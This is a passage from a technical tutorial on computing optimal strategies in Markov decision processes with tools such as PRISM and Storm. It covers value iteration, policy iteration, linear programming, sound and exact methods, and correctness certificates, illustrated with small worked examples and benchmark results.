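An expected reward is infinite if a run might never reach the target, as in the commuter's case. It is also infinite in Orchard if the user shortens the target to `F "PlayersWon"`, because every strategy sometimes loses. PRISM's developers chose this definition because a run that never reaches its target often keeps accumulating reward, for example when the reward measures time. The minimum is finite only if at least one strategy reaches the target with probability 1, and the maximum only if every strategy does. Even if the delivery robot never broke down, its maximum expected time to reach room A would be infinite, because it could stay in the depot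 forever.

The same rule applies to more complex targets. According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, the tool can also add up rewards until an LTL formula becomes true, if the formula uses only `F`, `U` and `X`. A query for the robot's expected time to visit both rooms would return infinity because of the breakdowns. In Orchard, the user can avoid this by including the lost games in the target, as in the original query.

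A bound normally applies only to the initial state. In the small Orchard game, `P>=0.5 [ F "won" ]` is true because even the worst strategy wins with probability 0.556 from the start. But if the first throw shows the raven, the players' best chance drops to 0.27. To check the bound in every reachable state, the user has to write `filter(forall, P>=0.5 [ F "won" ])`, which is false here. According to the PRISM manual, older versions treated bounds differently, so a formula from an old case study may not mean the same thing today.

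## Computing an optimal strategy

Simple targets, nested probabilities and LTL formulas all lead to the same task. The model checker has to find the best probability of reaching a target from every state, and a strategy that achieves it. A model with four states is enough to follow the computation by hand. In state A, the decision-maker can try for the goal directly or take a detour through state B:

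| State and action | Goal | Failure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A, detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, only action | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Goal and failure are final. Always taking the detour is better than going directly, which succeeds with probability 0.6. B leads to the goal with probability 0.4 and, with probability 0.5, back to A, where the decision-maker can try again. If they always take the detour, A and B have the same value $x = 0.4 + 0.5x$, so $x = 0.8$.

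This model has only two memoryless strategies to compare, but a model with 100 states and two actions in each has $2^{100}$, which is more than $10^{30}$. A model checker therefore needs a method that doesn't check every strategy individually.

### States with value 0 or 1

The first step is a graph search to find which states can reach the goal at all. It needs no arithmetic because the answer depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Forejt and colleagues note that this saves time and reduces rounding errors later.

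To find the states with value 0, the model checker searches backwards from the goal. It starts with a set containing the goal and repeatedly adds every state that has an action with some chance of leading to a state already in the set. In the example, it adds A and B in the first pass. It never adds failure, which therefore has value 0.

The model checker finds the states with value 1 by repeating a search. It starts with all states as candidates and searches backwards from the goal, using only actions whose outcomes are all candidates. It then removes the candidates it did not reach and searches again. The first search reaches every state except failure. The second search cannot use "direct" or the action in B, because both can end in failure. It cannot use the detour either, because the detour leads only to B, which the search has not reached. Only the goal is left, so it is the only state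 with value 1.

If B led to the goal with probability 0.5 and back to A with probability 0.5, both A and B would stay in the set. The decision-maker could retry until they reached the goal, and the model checker would report a probability of 1 without further computation.

For the lowest probability of reaching the goal, a state has value 0 if some strategy can avoid the goal forever. In this case, the backward search adds a state only if every action in that state has some chance of leading into the set.

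### The Bellman equation

The values of the remaining states satisfy the equation from the commuter example:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s'),$$

with the values 0 and 1 already filled in. This is the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman. It expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors, assuming that the decision-maker picks the best action now and continues optimally. In the retry model, it becomes

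$$V(A) = \max\{0.6,\; V(B)\}, \qquad V(B) = 0.4 + 0.5\,V(A).$$

Without the maximum, these would be ordinary linear equations. Value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming are three ways to deal with the maximum.

### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 for every state except those with value 1, and repeatedly inserts the current estimates into the right-hand side of the equation:

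$$x_{n+1}(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_n(s').$$

In the retry model, the first rounds are:

| Round | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Best action in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | direct |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | direct |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | detour |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.75 | detour |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | detour |

The estimate after $n$ rounds is the highest probability of reaching the goal within $n$ steps, which is why "direct" comes out ahead at first. With two steps left, the detour allows only one attempt from B, which succeeds with probability 0.4. With three steps left, the decision-maker can take the detour and then go directly if B sends them back, which raises the probability of success to $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$.

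The same procedure therefore solves problems with a step limit $k$. The model checker stops after $k$ rounds and keeps the best action from each round.

Without a limit, the estimates approach 0.8 but never reach it. The error halves every two rounds, and after 37 rounds both estimates are within one millionth of the true value. In general the true value is unknown, so deciding when to stop is a separate problem.

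A common variant, Gauss–Seidel value iteration, uses each new estimate immediately instead of waiting for the next round. If the program updates A first and then B, the first round gives (0.6, 0.7) and the second (0.7, 0.75). The error now halves in every round, so 19 rounds are enough. The program also stores one list of estimates instead of two. On a 166,016-state model of a consensus protocol, Forejt and colleagues needed 35,403 rounds with this variant and 70,681 without it.

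For expected rewards, the update adds the action's reward to the sum. Before the updates begin, the model checker uses the graph search to find the states whose expected reward is infinite.

### Policy iteration

Policy iteration works with complete strategies. It starts with any memoryless strategy and alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the value of every state under the current strategy.
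2. In each state, switch to the action that looks best according to these values, if it is better than the current one.

Suppose the algorithm starts with "direct". Under this strategy, A has value 0.6 and B has value $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. The detour leads to B, so it has value 0.7, and the algorithm switches to it. A and B then both have value 0.8. "Direct" still has value 0.6, so no action is better than the current one, and the algorithm stops with the exact answer after one switch.

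The value 0.7 that prompted the switch was too low because it was calculated as if the decision-maker would take the detour once and go directly if they came back to A. It was still high enough to show that the detour was an improvement, and the next evaluation gave the correct number.

Fixing the strategy removes the maximum from the Bellman equation, leaving one linear equation per state. For a model with $N$ states and $M$ actions, solving these equations by elimination takes on the order of $N^3$ arithmetic operations, and looking for better actions takes on the order of $MN^2$ (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*). One pass of policy iteration can therefore take much more computation than a round of value iteration, but policy iteration usually needs far fewer passes. For large models, tools often solve the linear equations approximately,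 by a method much like value iteration. The answer is then no longer exact, and an error can hide a better action.

### Linear programming

A linear program looks for the smallest or largest value of a linear expression whose variables satisfy a list of linear inequalities. To obtain one from the Bellman equation, we replace the maximum by one inequality per action:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{s} x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'} \ \text{ for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

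again with the values 0 and 1 filled in. Each inequality requires the value of a state to be at least what the action offers. For the retry model, the task is to minimise $x_A + x_B$ subject to

$$x_A \ge 0.6, \qquad x_A \ge x_B, \qquad x_B \ge 0.4 + 0.5\,x_A.$$

Many pairs satisfy these inequalities, including (1, 1). The last two give $x_A \ge 0.4 + 0.5\,x_A$, so $x_A$ must be at least 0.8, and then so must $x_B$. The minimum is therefore at (0.8, 0.8). The detour is the optimal action because its inequality holds with equality at this point, while the one for "direct" has a slack of 0.2. For the lowest probability, the program maximises the sum with all the inequalities reversed.

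The linear program for the commuter with a limit on risk looked different, because its variables were the expected number of times that the strategy takes each action. The same can be done here. For a decision-maker who starts in A, the task is to maximise $0.6\,y_{\text{direct}} + 0.4\,y_B$ subject to

$$y_{\text{direct}} + y_{\text{detour}} = 1 + 0.5\,y_B, \qquad y_B = y_{\text{detour}}.$$

The best solution takes the detour twice on average and never takes the direct route, which gives $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. Linear programs come in such pairs, called primal and dual, and both have the same optimal value.

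### Ties and strategies that never arrive

Now give the decision-maker a third action in A, "wait", which leaves them in A. It adds nothing useful, and the best probability is still 0.8. But it causes trouble for every method, because waiting once and then continuing optimally also succeeds with probability 0.8. The Bellman equation for A becomes

$$V(A) = \max\{0.6,\; V(B),\; V(A)\}.$$

If the model checker computes the values and then picks any action that attains the maximum, it can pick "wait". A decision-maker who follows this strategy waits forever and reaches the goal with probability 0. The linear program has the same weakness, because its inequality for "wait" is $x_A \ge x_A$. This always holds with equality, so looking for equalities does not rule out "wait".

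The equations also have more than one solution now. Besides (0.8, 0.8), the pair (1, 0.9) satisfies both, as does every pair in between. The true values are the smallest solution. Value iteration from 0 approaches this solution from below, and the linear program finds it because it minimises. Value iteration from 1 would converge to (1, 0.9) instead.

Forejt and colleagues extract the strategy during value iteration. In each round, they change a state's recorded action only if the state's estimate has strictly increased. Waiting in A gives the previous estimate for A, so it never causes an increase. The recorded action is "direct" after the first round and "detour" from the third round on.

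This also works for loops through several states. Some state in the loop is the first to reach the loop's highest final estimate. When its action was recorded, no other state in the loop had an estimate that high, so the action must have some chance of leading out of the loop. States with value 1 need separate treatment, because an estimate that starts at 1 never increases. Forejt and colleagues skip the search for value-1 states when they need a strategy, so that only the goal starts at 1.

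If the exact values are known, the model checker can extract the strategy with another backward search. It starts from the goal and gives each state an optimal action that has some chance of leading to the goal or to a state that already has an action. B comes first because its action can reach the goal. Then A gets the detour, which leads to B. The search cannot choose "wait" for A, because that leads only back to A.

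Another solution is to remove the loop before the computation starts. State A with the action "wait" is an end component, since a strategy can stay there forever. Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017), in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, define a reduced MDP in which a single state replaces each maximal end component and keeps only the actions that are not part of it. In the retry model, this removes "wait" and leaves "direct" and "detour". If an end component has several states, the final strategy must also specify how to reach the state where the chosen exit is available.

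Policy iteration needs two precautions. If it starts with "wait", the equation for A is $x_A = x_A$, which every number satisfies. The model checker must first detect that this strategy never reaches the goal and set the value to 0. The algorithm then switches to "direct" and after that to the detour. It must also keep the current action when another action has the same value. If it switched from the detour back to "wait", the value of A would drop to 0 and the algorithm would repeat the same steps.

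To minimize the probability of reaching the goal, a strategy can choose any action that attains the minimum in each state, even if several tie. The graph search has already assigned the value 0 to every state from which some strategy can avoid the goal forever, and the equations for the other states have only one solution.

Minimising an expected cost is riskier, because a zero-cost loop can make the computed value itself wrong. Suppose every step costs 1 except waiting, which costs 0, and the user asks for the lowest expected cost of reaching either goal or failure. The correct answer is 1, achieved by going directly. But value iteration starting from 0 computes $\min\{1,\; 1 + x_B,\; 0 + x_A\}$ for A, which is 0 in every round. It assigns waiting forever a cost of 0, although a run that never reaches the target has infinite cost by definition. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by removing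 the end components in which all costs are 0.

### Why discounting makes the problem easier

A discount would break the tie. If the decision-maker earns $0.9^k$ for reaching the goal at step $k$, then in A the detour is worth about 0.545, going directly 0.54, and waiting once before the detour about 0.490. Each wait reduces the value by a tenth, so waiting can no longer be optimal.

A discount factor $\gamma$ makes the Bellman update a contraction, which means that applying the update to any two lists of estimates shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. The equations therefore have exactly one solution, value iteration converges to it from any starting point, and the error falls at a known rate.

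Without a discount, none of this is guaranteed. In the retry model with "wait", the update leaves both (0.8, 0.8) and (1, 0.9) unchanged, so they stay 0.2 apart. Even without "wait", a single update need not reduce the error. For example, one update turns the estimates (0.8, 0.7) into (0.7, 0.8), which moves an error of 0.1 from B to A, and the next update halves that error.

Once the model checker has replaced the end components by single states, every strategy eventually reaches a target or a state with value 0. Hartmanns and colleagues explain that value iteration with guaranteed results needs this property to converge. The errors then shrink in the long run, but possibly very slowly.

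### Worst-case running times

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the input. Hartmanns and colleagues summarise what theory says about the three methods:

| Method | Fixed discount factor | No discount |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Policy iteration | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Linear programming | Polynomial | Polynomial |

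A model in their guide shows why value iteration can be slow. From a starting state, a run enters one of two chains of $n$ states with equal probability. One chain ends in the goal and the other in failure. At every state along the way, the run moves forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start. By symmetry, the starting state has value 1/2, but its estimate stays at 0 until round $n$, when it rises to only $(1/2)^n$. For $n = 20$, the model has only 41 states, but value iteration needs about a million rounds to halve the remaining error.

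A large step limit also makes the problem hard, even though the number is short to write down. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that computing an optimal strategy for a given number of steps is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm takes exponential time on some of these problems.

Each strategy in policy iteration is better than the last, so the number of iterations is at most the number of memoryless strategies, which is $k^n$ for $n$ states with $k$ actions each. *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration* (2014) lowers this limit to roughly $k^n/n$, which is still exponential in $n$.

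Researchers took longer to find models on which policy iteration is that slow. Littman and colleagues describe a family of models with $N$ states on which a variant that switches only one state at a time goes through $2^{N/2-2}$ strategies, even though the first strategy and the optimal one differ in a single state. At the time, nobody knew whether the standard version, which switches all states at once, could also take exponentially many steps. Fearnley (2010) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* that it can for undiscounted total rewards and long-run averages.

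Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, found that policy iteration can take more than polynomial time even without chance. In their models, every action has a single certain outcome and no state has more than two actions. The strategies encode binary numbers, and policy iteration counts through them one by one. The discount factor moves closer to 1 as the models grow, so the result is consistent with the polynomial bound for a fixed discount. Zhong and Ye contrast this with a rule that changes the action only in the state with the largest gain and then re-evaluates the strategy. That rule takes polynomial time on models without chance.

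Linear programming has had polynomial algorithms since around 1980, but the number of arithmetic operations they need grows with the number of digits in the input. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that such algorithms are called "weakly polynomial". The number of operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the number of variables and inequalities. In June 2026, *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still described finding one as an outstanding open problem. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI published such an algorithm on 24 November. Littman and colleagues had pointed out that such an algorithm would also solve MDPs in strongly polynomial time. However, Feinberg and Huang (2013) showed in *The Value Iteration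 Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* that, even with a discount, the running time of value iteration has no bound that depends only on the numbers of states and actions.

On the same day, OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. In its textbook form, the simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges of the region that the inequalities describe. The result shows that some regions have corners so many edges apart that no method that moves this way can run in polynomial time on all linear programs.

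This obstacle does not arise for discounted MDPs. In the dual program, each corner corresponds to a memoryless strategy, and we can turn any strategy into any other in at most $N$ moves by changing the action in one state at a time. A short path therefore always exists, though a particular version of the simplex method may still take a long one.

Linear programming has a better worst case than value iteration, but Hartmanns and colleagues found that it was almost always slower in practice. Most model checkers use a form of value iteration by default.

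### Solving in order and starting from a good guess

Two techniques can speed up some or all of the three methods. Topological ordering divides the model into groups of states that can all reach one another, and solves each group after the groups that can be reached from it. When the model checker starts on a group, it already knows the values of all the states outside it that a run can enter next.

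This works well for the small Orchard game because the amount of fruit and the raven's distance never increase. When one apple and no cherries are left and the raven is one step away, the players win if they throw an apple or the basket, lose if they throw the raven, and stay in the same state if they throw a cherry. Their chance of winning is therefore $v = 1/2 + v/4$, which gives $v = 2/3$. With the raven two steps away, the equation is $w = 1/2 + w/4 + (1/4)(2/3)$, which gives $w = 8/9$. A few similar equations give 19/24 and 20/27, the two winning chances that the players compare when they have thrown the basket. Ordering does not help in the retry model, because A and B can reach each other and have to be solved together.

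A warm start uses a few rounds of value iteration to give another method a better starting point. After two rounds in the retry model, the estimates are (0.6, 0.7), so the detour looks better than going directly. Policy iteration can start with the detour and needs no switch. For linear programming, the estimates serve as lower bounds on the variables, which shrinks the region the solver has to search. If the model includes "wait", a starting strategy taken from the estimates may choose it because of a tie, for example after three rounds, when both estimates are 0.7. Policy iteration then gives A the value 0 and takes two switches to return to the detour.

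## Checking that the computed probability is correct

Value iteration usually never reaches the exact value, so the program needs a stopping rule. By default, PRISM stops when no estimate has changed by more than a millionth of its value in the last round, according to its manual. This works well when the estimates converge quickly, but estimates that converge slowly can change very little in each round while still being far from the true values.

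This can go wrong in the first example, where the commuter gets to work with probability 0.9 by driving and 0.95 by always waiting. Suppose the modeller divides time into much shorter steps, so that each step of waiting gets the commuter to work with probability 0.00000095, leaves them stranded with probability 0.00000005, and otherwise changes nothing. Always waiting still succeeds with probability 0.95. After one round of value iteration, the estimate for home is 0.9, from driving. In the next round, waiting one step before driving raises the estimate by only 0.00000005. The program therefore stops and reports 0.9, although the remaining error is a million times as large as the last change.

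Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP where the correct probability is 0.75. With a threshold of $10^{-6}$, both tools returned 0.7248. A threshold of $10^{-8}$ gave 0.7497, but the output does not show how much error remains.

### A hard case for every method

Hartmanns and colleagues constructed a family of models, $M_n$, on which every method they tested eventually fails or becomes very slow. It extends the two-chain model from the previous section, where a run is equally likely to enter a chain that leads to the goal or one that leads to failure. At every state along the chains, the decision-maker now has two actions:

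- "Move" leads one step forward or back to the start, each with probability 1/2.
- "Jump" leads directly to the goal or to failure, each with probability 1/2.

The decision-maker maximises the chance of reaching the goal by jumping in the last state before failure and moving in every other state. Let $v$ be the value of the start. The last state before the goal has value $1/2 + v/2$, and the last state before failure has value $1/2$. A run is equally likely to reach either of them first, so $v$ is the average of these two values, which gives $v = 2/3$. By symmetry, the lowest probability is $1/3$.

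For $n = 20$, naive value iteration in Storm and mcsta returns 0.500 for the maximum and 0.247 for the minimum. Both numbers follow from the stopping rule. The tools update the states from the ends of the chains towards the start and use each new estimate immediately. In the first round, jumping gives every state in the chains an estimate of 1/2, so the start also gets 1/2. In the second round, moving becomes better in the last state before the goal, whose estimate rises to 3/4. This gain of 1/4 halves with every step back along the chain, so the estimate at the start rises by only $2^{-21}$, or about 0.0000005. In the third round, every estimate rises by less than a millionth of its value, so the tools stop.

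For the minimum, let $x$ be the current estimate for the start. A run reaches each of the two last states with probability $2^{-19}$ before it returns to the start, so one round changes the estimate by

$$2^{-19}\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac32 x\right).$$

This is zero only at $x = 1/3$, but it falls below a millionth of $x$ when $x$ reaches 0.247, after about 470,000 rounds. PRISM would stop before then, with an error, because its default limit is 10,000 rounds. That limit doesn't help with the maximum, because the estimates settle near 1/2 almost immediately.

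### Interval iteration

An algorithm is sound if its answer is guaranteed to lie within a stated error of the true value. Interval iteration achieves this by running value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1. The true value always lies between the two estimates, so once they are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, their midpoint is within $\varepsilon$ of it.

In the retry model from the previous section, states A and B both have value 0.8, and the intervals close in on it:

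| Round | Interval for A | Interval for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.7 to 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.825 |

If A also has the action "wait", the upper estimates get stuck at 1 for A and 0.9 for B, because waiting is always worth as much as the current estimate for A. The gap never closes, so the algorithm doesn't stop.

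The same can happen in any end component, because its states can keep one another's estimates too high. The model checker therefore has to collapse each end component into a single state before computing a maximum, as described in the previous section, but the graph search is enough for a minimum.

Expected rewards need a different starting point because they have no general upper limit like the limit of 1 for probabilities. Quatmann and Katoen describe a method, published by Baier and colleagues in 2017, that computes an upper bound on the average number of times a run visits each state. It then multiplies these bounds by the rewards to get an upper bound on the expected reward.

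Interval iteration solved the 0.75 example correctly in both tools, but it took roughly 300,000 rounds.

### Sound and optimistic value iteration

Sound value iteration is the name of a particular algorithm, which Quatmann and Katoen designed to avoid the need for starting values. Take a fixed strategy and call a run undecided while it is neither at the goal nor in a state with value 0. Let $r_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching the goal from $s$ within $k$ steps, and $u_k(s)$ the probability of still being undecided after $k$ steps. The algorithm computes both by ordinary value iteration, and then the ratio

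$$q(s) = \frac{r_k(s)}{1-u_k(s)},$$

which is the share of successes among the runs from $s$ that are decided within $k$ steps. A run that is still undecided continues from some undecided state for another $k$ steps, and so on. Its chance of success must therefore lie between the smallest and the largest of these shares:

$$r_k(s) + u_k(s)\,\min_t q(t) \;\le\; V(s) \;\le\; r_k(s) + u_k(s)\,\max_t q(t).$$

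If the decision-maker in the retry model always takes the detour, then after two steps $r_2 = 0.4$ and $u_2 = 0.5$ for both A and B. Both shares are $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, so the upper and lower bounds agree, while interval iteration still bounds A's value between 0.6 and 0.9. This case is unusually easy because both states have the same value. Quatmann and Katoen extended the method to MDPs, where the best strategy is not known in advance, and measured an average speed-up of about 20% on their benchmarks.

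Optimistic value iteration runs the naive method until the estimates appear to have converged, then checks the result by guessing slightly higher values and applying one Bellman update to them. If no value rises, the guess is a proven upper bound, because further updates cannot raise it and the true values are the smallest solution of the Bellman equation.

After five rounds in the retry model, both lower estimates are 0.75. Suppose the algorithm guesses 0.85 for both. The update gives 0.85 for A and $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.825$ for B, so neither value rises and 0.85 is an upper bound. A guess of 0.77 fails because B rises to 0.785, so the algorithm has to continue. On $M_{20}$, a guess just above 0.5 would also fail, since no false upper bound can pass the test.

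Quatmann (2022), in *What is the Best Algorithm for Probabilistic Model Checking?*, considered sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration the two most promising variants for running time. In newer experiments by Hartmanns and colleagues, no sound variant was clearly the fastest. All of them can still be slow on $M_n$, and for very large $n$ the estimates rise in steps too small for the computer's number format to represent.

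### Exact arithmetic

Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so every operation can introduce a small rounding error. A model checker can avoid this by calculating with fractions whose numerators and denominators are whole numbers of any length. Storm's exact engine gives the correct answers on $M_n$.

One exact method, rational search, uses value iteration to get close to the solution, rounds the estimates to nearby simple fractions, and checks whether these satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. In the retry model, an estimate of 0.79999 would be rounded to 4/5, which passes this check. Another exact method is policy iteration that solves the linear equations exactly. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most efficient exact algorithm in practice.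 Exact arithmetic can produce very long fractions, which take time and memory to compute with.

### Errors in linear programming and policy iteration

In theory, linear programming and policy iteration give exact answers. With floating-point numbers, both go wrong on $M_n$. Hartmanns and colleagues used the default settings of each solver and recorded the largest $n$ for which the answer was within 0.01 of the truth:

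| Method or solver | Largest $n$ with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Policy iteration in Storm | 20 |
| COPT, CPLEX, Gurobi | 18 |
| HiGHS, Mosek | 22 |
| GLPK | 24 |
| Glop | 25 |
| lp_solve | 28 |
| SoPlex (floating-point mode) | 34 |

For larger $n$, most of the tools return about 1/2 for both the minimum and the maximum, so agreement between tools is weak evidence that a result is correct. On $M_{20}$, three commercial linear programming solvers and naive value iteration in two independent tools all give the same wrong maximum.

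The linear programming errors come from tolerances. A solver accepts a solution that violates an inequality by less than a set amount, which is $10^{-6}$ by default in Gurobi and $10^{-7}$ in HiGHS. Without a tolerance, the inequalities for $M_n$ require the start to have a value of at least 2/3. But if we set the start to 1/2 and choose the other values to match, only one inequality is violated, by $2^{-(n+1)}$. This amount first drops below $10^{-6}$ at $n = 19$ and below $10^{-7}$ at $n = 23$, which are the values of $n$ where Gurobi and HiGHS begin to fail. With the tolerance set to $10^{-9}$, the smallest value Gurobi allows, both are correct up to $n = 28$. Every tolerance is too large for some $n$, so no setting is safe for all models.

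Policy iteration can stop at a suboptimal strategy if it evaluates strategies only approximately. Suppose that action $a$ reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise fails. Action $b$ reaches the goal with probability $\delta/2$, fails with probability $\delta/2$, and otherwise returns to the start. Repeating $b$ succeeds with probability 0.5. If the algorithm starts with $a$, it compares 0.1 with the value of trying $b$ once and then returning to $a$, which is $0.1 + 0.4\delta$. If the computed value of $a$ is off by more than $0.4\delta$, the algorithm can miss the improvement and stop with $a$. Its answer is then 0.4 too low, even if each evaluation was accurate to within, for example, a millionth. Hartmanns and colleagues use this example to prove that policy iteration can have a larger error than the solver it uses to evaluate strategies. One remedy is to compute an interval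 for the value of each action and stop only when the lower bound for one action is above the upper bounds for all the others.

### How often the errors occur

$M_n$ is an artificial model, so Hartmanns and colleagues also tested the algorithms on 80 instances from existing benchmark collections. To get a manageable but varied set, they kept only instances that took at least one algorithm more than 5 seconds and that at least one algorithm solved within 120 seconds. This left 144 instances, from which they removed near-duplicates by hand. Of the 80 that remained, 50 come from a standard collection of case studies, 18 are grid worlds, and 12 contain end components that are difficult to handle. Each run was limited to 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. They counted an answer as wrong if its relative error was more than 0.001.

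| Method | Tool | Correct or solved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive value iteration | Storm | 74 | 5 |
| Naive value iteration | mcsta | 72 | 7 |
| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 |
| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi | Storm | 47 | 1 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi | mcsta | 45 | 1 |
| Exact policy iteration, solved in topological order | Storm | 50 | 0 |
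| Rational search | Storm | 25 | 0 |
| Exact linear programming with SoPlex | Storm | 10 | 0 |

Naive value iteration was the fastest method, but two of the sound methods solved more instances correctly. Only 71 of the 80 instances have a reference result, so the true number of wrong answers may be higher. The linear programming runs used almost no preprocessing. Solving the model in topological order and starting from a few rounds of value iteration both helped.

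A sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if its implementation has a bug. In mcsta, optimistic value iteration was wrong on 2 instances, interval iteration on 12 and sound value iteration on 13. The researchers believe that bugs in mcsta's code for collapsing end components caused at least some of these wrong answers.

Hard models are common in some applications. The researchers also tested 200 models from a project on runtime monitoring, where a program repeatedly uses a system's sensor reports to estimate the risk of letting the system continue. This risk is a conditional probability, and the usual way to compute one produces a model with many transitions back to the start, much like $M_n$. Value iteration gave wrong answers on many of these models, and policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better. A user who transforms a model before solving it should therefore check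 that the transformation has not added many transitions back to the start.

### Certificates

The model checker can output a certificate along with its result. A much simpler program can check this certificate, so the user doesn't have to trust the model checker. Chatterjee and colleagues developed certificates for reachability probabilities and expected rewards in any finite MDP, and extended Storm to produce them.

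To certify upper bounds, the model checker only has to supply a number for each state. The certificate checker then applies one Bellman update and confirms that no number rises, as in optimistic value iteration. In the retry model, assigning 0.8 to both A and B passes this check, even if A has the action "wait".

Lower bounds are harder to check because false values can pass the test that no number falls. With "wait" available, 1 for A and 0.9 for B would pass. The certificate therefore also gives each state a rank, which is an upper limit on how many steps away the goal is. For a maximum, the checker uses only actions whose successors' values average at least the state's claimed value. One of these actions must have a possible successor with a lower rank, and every state with a positive claimed value needs a finite rank.

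For the correct value of 0.8, the goal has rank 0, B has rank 1 and A has rank 2, because the detour gives A its value and leads to B. Under the false value of 1, the detour is worth 0.9 and going directly is worth 0.6, so only "wait" gives A the claimed value. Waiting leads back to A, which cannot have a lower rank than itself, so the checker rejects the certificate.

The checker uses exact fractions, so even tiny rounding errors can make a certificate invalid. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates for this reason. Chatterjee and colleagues reduced the problem by rounding lower estimates down and upper estimates up, and by mixing each new estimate with a little of the old one so that the estimates kept moving in one direction. Using both this version of interval iteration and exact policy iteration, they certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances.

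Producing a certificate usually took up to twice as long as solving the model without one with exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. Models with more than ten million states usually exceeded the 15-minute time limit. The researchers also wrote a separate checker and proved its method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The checker usually takes less than 30 seconds for a model with a million states. The proof doesn't cover the step that builds the MDP from a PRISM or JANI file, so a bug there could still lead to a valid certificate for the wrong model.

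### Choosing an algorithm and a precision

Hartmanns and colleagues recommend optimistic or ordinary value iteration as a sensible default, but if the answer matters, the user should choose a version with an error guarantee. The default in PRISM 4.11 is ordinary value iteration. It was also the default in Storm when Quatmann and Katoen tested both tools in 2018. Since defaults can change, it is safer to select the method explicitly:

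1. **Decide how much error is acceptable.** Suppose the commuter accepts a 0.06 risk of getting stranded, and the lowest achievable risk is 0.05. Any error below 0.01 is then small enough. If the limit were exactly 0.05, only an exact method could settle the question. For rare events, the error should be relative, because an absolute error of $10^{-6}$ says almost nothing about a failure probability of $10^{-9}$.

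2. **Run a sound method.** In PRISM, `-ii` selects interval iteration, and `-epsilon` sets the precision, which is relative by default. Hard models may need more than the default 10,000 rounds, which the user can raise with `-maxiters`. Storm has the switch `--sound`. If the run doesn't finish on a model with end components, the user should check that the tool collapses them. PRISM's switch for this is `-pmaxquotient`.

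3. **If this is too slow, change the algorithm before lowering the precision.** Solving in topological order often helps, and PRISM offers it as `-topological`. Policy iteration or linear programming may be faster on a particular model, and a smaller version of the model can show which to try. Their floating-point answers need a separate check.

4. **Use exact arithmetic or a certificate** if the limit lies inside the computed interval or a wrong answer would be costly. Both tools have an `-exact` option (`--exact` in Storm), though PRISM's manual describes its own as suitable only for relatively small models. If the full model is too large, an exact result for a smaller version can at least reveal whether the faster method has trouble with this kind of model.

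## Examining a strategy before using it

The best strategy for one query can do badly on properties the query leaves out. Before using a strategy, the user can therefore apply it to the MDP and run further queries on the induced Markov chain. The chain contains no choices, so `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?` give the same answer.

Volk and colleagues do this for the full Orchard game. The strategy with the best chance of winning, 0.6314, collects all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.773. A strategy designed to collect the cherries achieves 0.912 by taking a cherry on every basket throw. Players can't win without all the cherries, so with the first strategy they clear the cherry tree and still lose in about 14% of games (0.773 − 0.631).

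The figure of 0.773 belongs to the particular strategy that Storm returned. Other strategies win just as often, because the choice between two equally full trees doesn't affect the chance of winning. It does affect the cherries, as a calculation by hand for the small game shows. The players win with probability 0.571 if they always take fruit from the fuller tree, however they break ties. If they break ties in favour of cherries, they collect both cherries with probability 0.706, but if they favour apples, the probability is only 0.639. A user with a second goal should therefore state it in a multi-objective query, such as

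`multi(Pmax=? [ F cherries=0 ], P>=0.57 [ F "won" ])`

### Strategies as decision trees

Storm stores the winning strategy as a list with one entry for each of the 22,469 states. Most entries are trivial, but 3,040 of them, too many to check by eye, cover states where the players have thrown the basket and can choose between at least two kinds of fruit.

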